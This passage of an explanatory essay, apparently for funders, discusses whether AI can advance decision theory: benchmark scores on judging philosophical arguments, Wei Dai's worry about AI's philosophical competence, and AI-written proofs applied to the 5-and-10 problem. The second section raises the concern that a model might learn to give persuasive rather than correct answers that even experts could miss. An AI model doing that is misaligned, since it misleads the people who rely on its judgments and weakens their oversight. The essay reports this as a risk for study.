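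The highest realistic average on those two is about 89. So the models apply known decision theories almost perfectly but are noticeably worse at judging whether a philosophical argument is good, a skill that matters more for finding a new theory. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect models to approach the limit on judging arguments in about a year. That makes a short wait look more reasonable, provided nobody has to make an irreversible decision in the meantime.

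Dai worries more broadly about AI's philosophical and strategic competence. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, he discussed whether it will inevitably fall dangerously far behind AI's ability in coding, mathematics and science. Training works best where developers can check the answers, and nobody can check answers about the right decision theory in the same way. A model might also learn to give answers that people find persuasive, whether or not they are right. A high score for agreeing with expert readers wouldn't rule this out, because the experts could share a mistake.

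Delegation also requires an AI to have some standard for what counts as a good philosophical argument before it can look for one, and it will use that standard to choose or train its successors. If the standard is poor, more thinking may not repair it. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem about agents that use a bad decision rule to choose their next one. But the problem with delegation is at least as much a reason to study how people do philosophy as it is to study decision theory.

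### Cheaper proofs

AI has improved fastest at the part of decision theory that people can check. Models can now write formal proofs, and a simple program can verify every step. This should help researchers prove results like those on FairBot and logical induction, which took small groups of specialists a long time to work out.

How much time AI saves theorists depends on how much of their work is proving theorems. Suppose a theorist spends 30% of her time on proofs and 70% on deciding what to prove. Even if AI did the proofs instantly, she would get through only about 1.4 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.7). If she spent 80% of her time on proofs, she would get through five times as much. MIRI's record suggests that decision theory is closer to the first case, because its researchers proved theorems but never found a good definition of counterfactuals.

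The 5-and-10 problem shows why a proof checker can't supply this definition. The agent's argument for taking the $5 is a valid proof, so a checker would approve it. Someone has to recognise that the result is absurd before looking for a better definition.

Fast AI proofs would still help theorists search for a good definition of counterfactuals. A theorist could propose a definition and have AI look for a simple world in which it makes an agent choose badly. Several repairs to the 5-and-10 problem fail in ways that took experts some effort to find, and AI might find such failures in an afternoon. This would work well where everyone agrees on the right choice, as with the two banknotes, but less well for cases like MacAskill's bomb, because philosophers who understand the example still disagree about which box the agent should take.

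For a funder, this makes decision theory more tractable, but it is also a reason to delay some of the work. If proofs are getting easier to produce every year, it makes little sense to pay people to spend the next two years on a difficult theorem that AI may soon prove. A small grant would stay useful for longer if it funded precise statements of the open questions and a collection of cases that any acceptable answer must handle, because both people and AI could use them.
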